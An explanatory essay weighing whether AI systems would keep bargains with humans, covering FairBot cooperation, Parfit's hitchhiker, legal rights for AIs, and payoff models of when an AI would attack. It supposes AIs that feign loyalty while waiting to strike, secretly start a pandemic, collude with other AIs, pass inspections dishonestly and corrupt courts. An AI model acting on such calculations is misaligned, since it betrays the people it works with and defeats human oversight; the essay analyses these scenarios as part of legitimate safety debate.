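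Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it. The researchers showed this works even when the two FairBots have different code in different programming languages.

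To get FairBot's cooperation, a program must actually cooperate, not just promise to. Two superintelligences might make deals in a similar way, using less rigid methods than formal proof. People can't read an AI's mind well enough to make such deals, and they would also have to predict what the AI would become. Yudkowsky and Soares say the deal with the young AI could work if people could do both. Their objection is therefore partly about human ignorance, which research could in principle reduce.

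### An AI that stays honourable

Some writers on AI alignment think that people could look for an AI that was still close to them in intelligence, was unwilling to lie, and could change itself so that it would really carry out a promise. They could offer it half the universe to stop anyone from building dangerous AI for a thousand years. If the AI preferred this deal to staying shut down, it would have a reason to become an agent that would keep the promise, because only then could it honestly agree.

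The idea resembles a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once they reach town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. But if the driver can read his face well, the hitchhiker gets the lift and survives only if he really will pay.

People aren't nearly as good at reading AIs. One suggested solution is to create isolated societies of simulated AIs that don't know about our world, and to read their private discussions. Members who lied to each other about how they would act would find it hard to plan together, so what they said in private might be good evidence of their character. But creating such societies, keeping them ignorant of the outside world and learning to understand them would probably be harder than building an advanced AI.

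The AI's character would also have to survive as it grew more capable. Suppose each major upgrade has a 99% chance of preserving its commitment. After 100 upgrades, the chance that the commitment remains is 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, each upgrade would have to preserve the commitment about 99.9% of the time. The AI might not need many upgrades, since one that thought like a very able person but ran a hundred times faster might be capable enough.

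Growth could also give an honest AI reasons to change its mind. A person who promises to help a group of aliens, then learns that they eat their own children, may think it right to break the promise. An AI with values very different from ours could come to feel the same way about a promise to help humanity.

### Living under the same law

Matthew Barnett thinks legal rights could keep most AIs peaceful even if they had no sense of honour. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines an AI that is about as capable as a person and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or committed fraud, it would risk being deactivated and making no more paperclips. If it could own property and trade openly, it would probably do better by earning money and buying paperclips.

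Barnett recognises that this wouldn't work for an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, though he thinks few AIs would want that. He also wants people to keep some direct controls on AIs. His example applies to an AI that the police could catch and deactivate, so it supports the claim that AIs of roughly human ability would lose out by breaking commitments. It gives little reason to think the same of an AI that the police couldn't catch.

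One commenter objected that even a weaker AI would look for profitable ways to break the rules. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it has $10 million and would lose everything if caught, starting the pandemic gives it a 60% chance of having $20 million, or $12 million on average, so it goes ahead. Better policing could deter it by raising the chance of catching it above 50%, but a more capable AI would be better at avoiding capture.

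Barnett pointed to Fearon's argument that parties who disagree can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The commenter replied that the bargain here would be extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the disease. People might also be unable to bargain over a plan they didn't know about.

### Would other AIs punish a breach?

An AI that could defeat humanity might still have rivals or partners of its own strength. Suppose it earns 3 a round from trade with humans and 30 from trade with other AIs, has a discount factor of 0.999, and would gain 5,000 by attacking humans. If the other AIs would stop trading with it after the attack, it would lose trade worth 33,000. If they wouldn't, it would lose only the 3,000 from its trade with humans.

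We can't assume that other AIs would care if one AI broke its commitments to humans, any more than European lenders cared when the United States broke its treaty with the Sioux. Other AIs might object if they traded with humans themselves, or if they thought that seizing human property would put their own at risk. But they could also help with the attack and share what they took. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce freely because, they warn, many copies of one AI could easily coordinate.

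If AIs could inspect each other's reasoning, they might be even less concerned about another AI's broken promise to humans. A human trader who hears that a supplier has cheated someone else worries about being next. An AI might see that another AI had cheated only partners who couldn't inspect its reasoning. The ability that lets powerful AIs trust each other could therefore spare them much of the reputational damage that would otherwise deter them from cheating people.

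### An AI that isn't sure it would win

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people don't usually know which of their dealings with someone will be the last. But they think one party can become so dominant that those dealings are obviously over, as the European powers did when they drove Native Americans off land promised to them. An AI might find this harder to judge because it might not know what weapons people had kept secret, or whether its apparent chance to take over was a test.

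Some doubt about success wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from attacking. If it values endless trade at 3,000, it would attack even with a one-in-three chance of failure. It can also wait while it becomes stronger or learns more. Suppose it has a 70% chance of success now, so an attack is worth 3,500. If it trades for another 100 rounds and its chance rises to 99%, the whole plan is worth about 4,760 today, so it does better to wait. People might see it continuing to trade and wrongly conclude that it is loyal.

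Doubt about winning would prevent an attack altogether only if people could keep the AI's chance of success at or below 60%. Salib and Goldstein propose improving human defences as the AI improves, which might achieve this for a while. A more patient AI would be easier to deter, since one with a discount factor of 0.9999 would value trade at 30,000 and prefer it even to certain victory.

### Promises that people make to each other

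AIs could also weaken agreements between people. Suppose two AI companies agree to take expensive safety measures instead of racing, and to share the profits from advanced AI equally, whichever company develops it. The safety measures cost the first company $20 billion, but it expects the second to make $100 billion and pay it half, so the deal looks worthwhile.

But the second company may have an AI agent that aims to enrich the company's shareholders and is willing to break the law. The agent could earn $90 billion through a business hidden from the courts and send the money straight to the shareholders. The company would show profits of $10 billion and owe only $5 billion. It could also use its AI to corrupt the court that was meant to settle any dispute. If the first company foresees this, it won't sign, even if everyone running the second is honest.

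One remedy is for both companies to use only AI agents that obey the law. A neutral inspector would check how each company trained its agents, and both companies would tell their agents that the agreement applied to them. Neither could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had access to the same technology. Salib and Goldstein cite a related proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI agents to want to comply with the law. The agreement would then depend on whether the inspector could tell an agent that had learned to want this from one that only behaved well during inspections, and on whether the agent still obeyed the law after it became more capable.

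### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides accept that a weak AI may keep its bargains and that an all-powerful one would have no practical reason to. Much of their disagreement is about how long an AI would stay between these extremes. If it cares only about what it can gain, it has reason to keep trading as long as

v/(1 − δ) ≥ pW,

where v is what it gains from humans in each round, p is its chance of defeating them and W is what victory would bring. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep v well above zero, and hope that law and better defences can hold down p and W. Yudkowsky and Soares expect p to approach 1 and v to become negligible. If v reaches zero, even an infinitely patient AI has nothing to gain from further trade.

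The inequality would matter less if people could identify an AI that would keep its word after it stopped needing them. To do that, they would have to predict how its character would change as it grew, and check the prediction without the AI's help. It would also matter less if other powerful agents would punish the AI for harming people, since the AI would then have more to lose by abandoning its commitments, even if people couldn't punish it themselves.

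The speed of the AI's growth affects what humans do as well. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade, because it benefits both sides, keeps a declining power from attacking before its rival gets stronger. In their model, this is true only if humans expect the peace to last long enough. Humans get a payoff of 3 from each round of trade and 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. If they expect the AI to become supreme and turn on them in fewer than 1,667 rounds, they do better to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. The peace would have to last about 32 years with one trade a week, or about four and a half with one a day.
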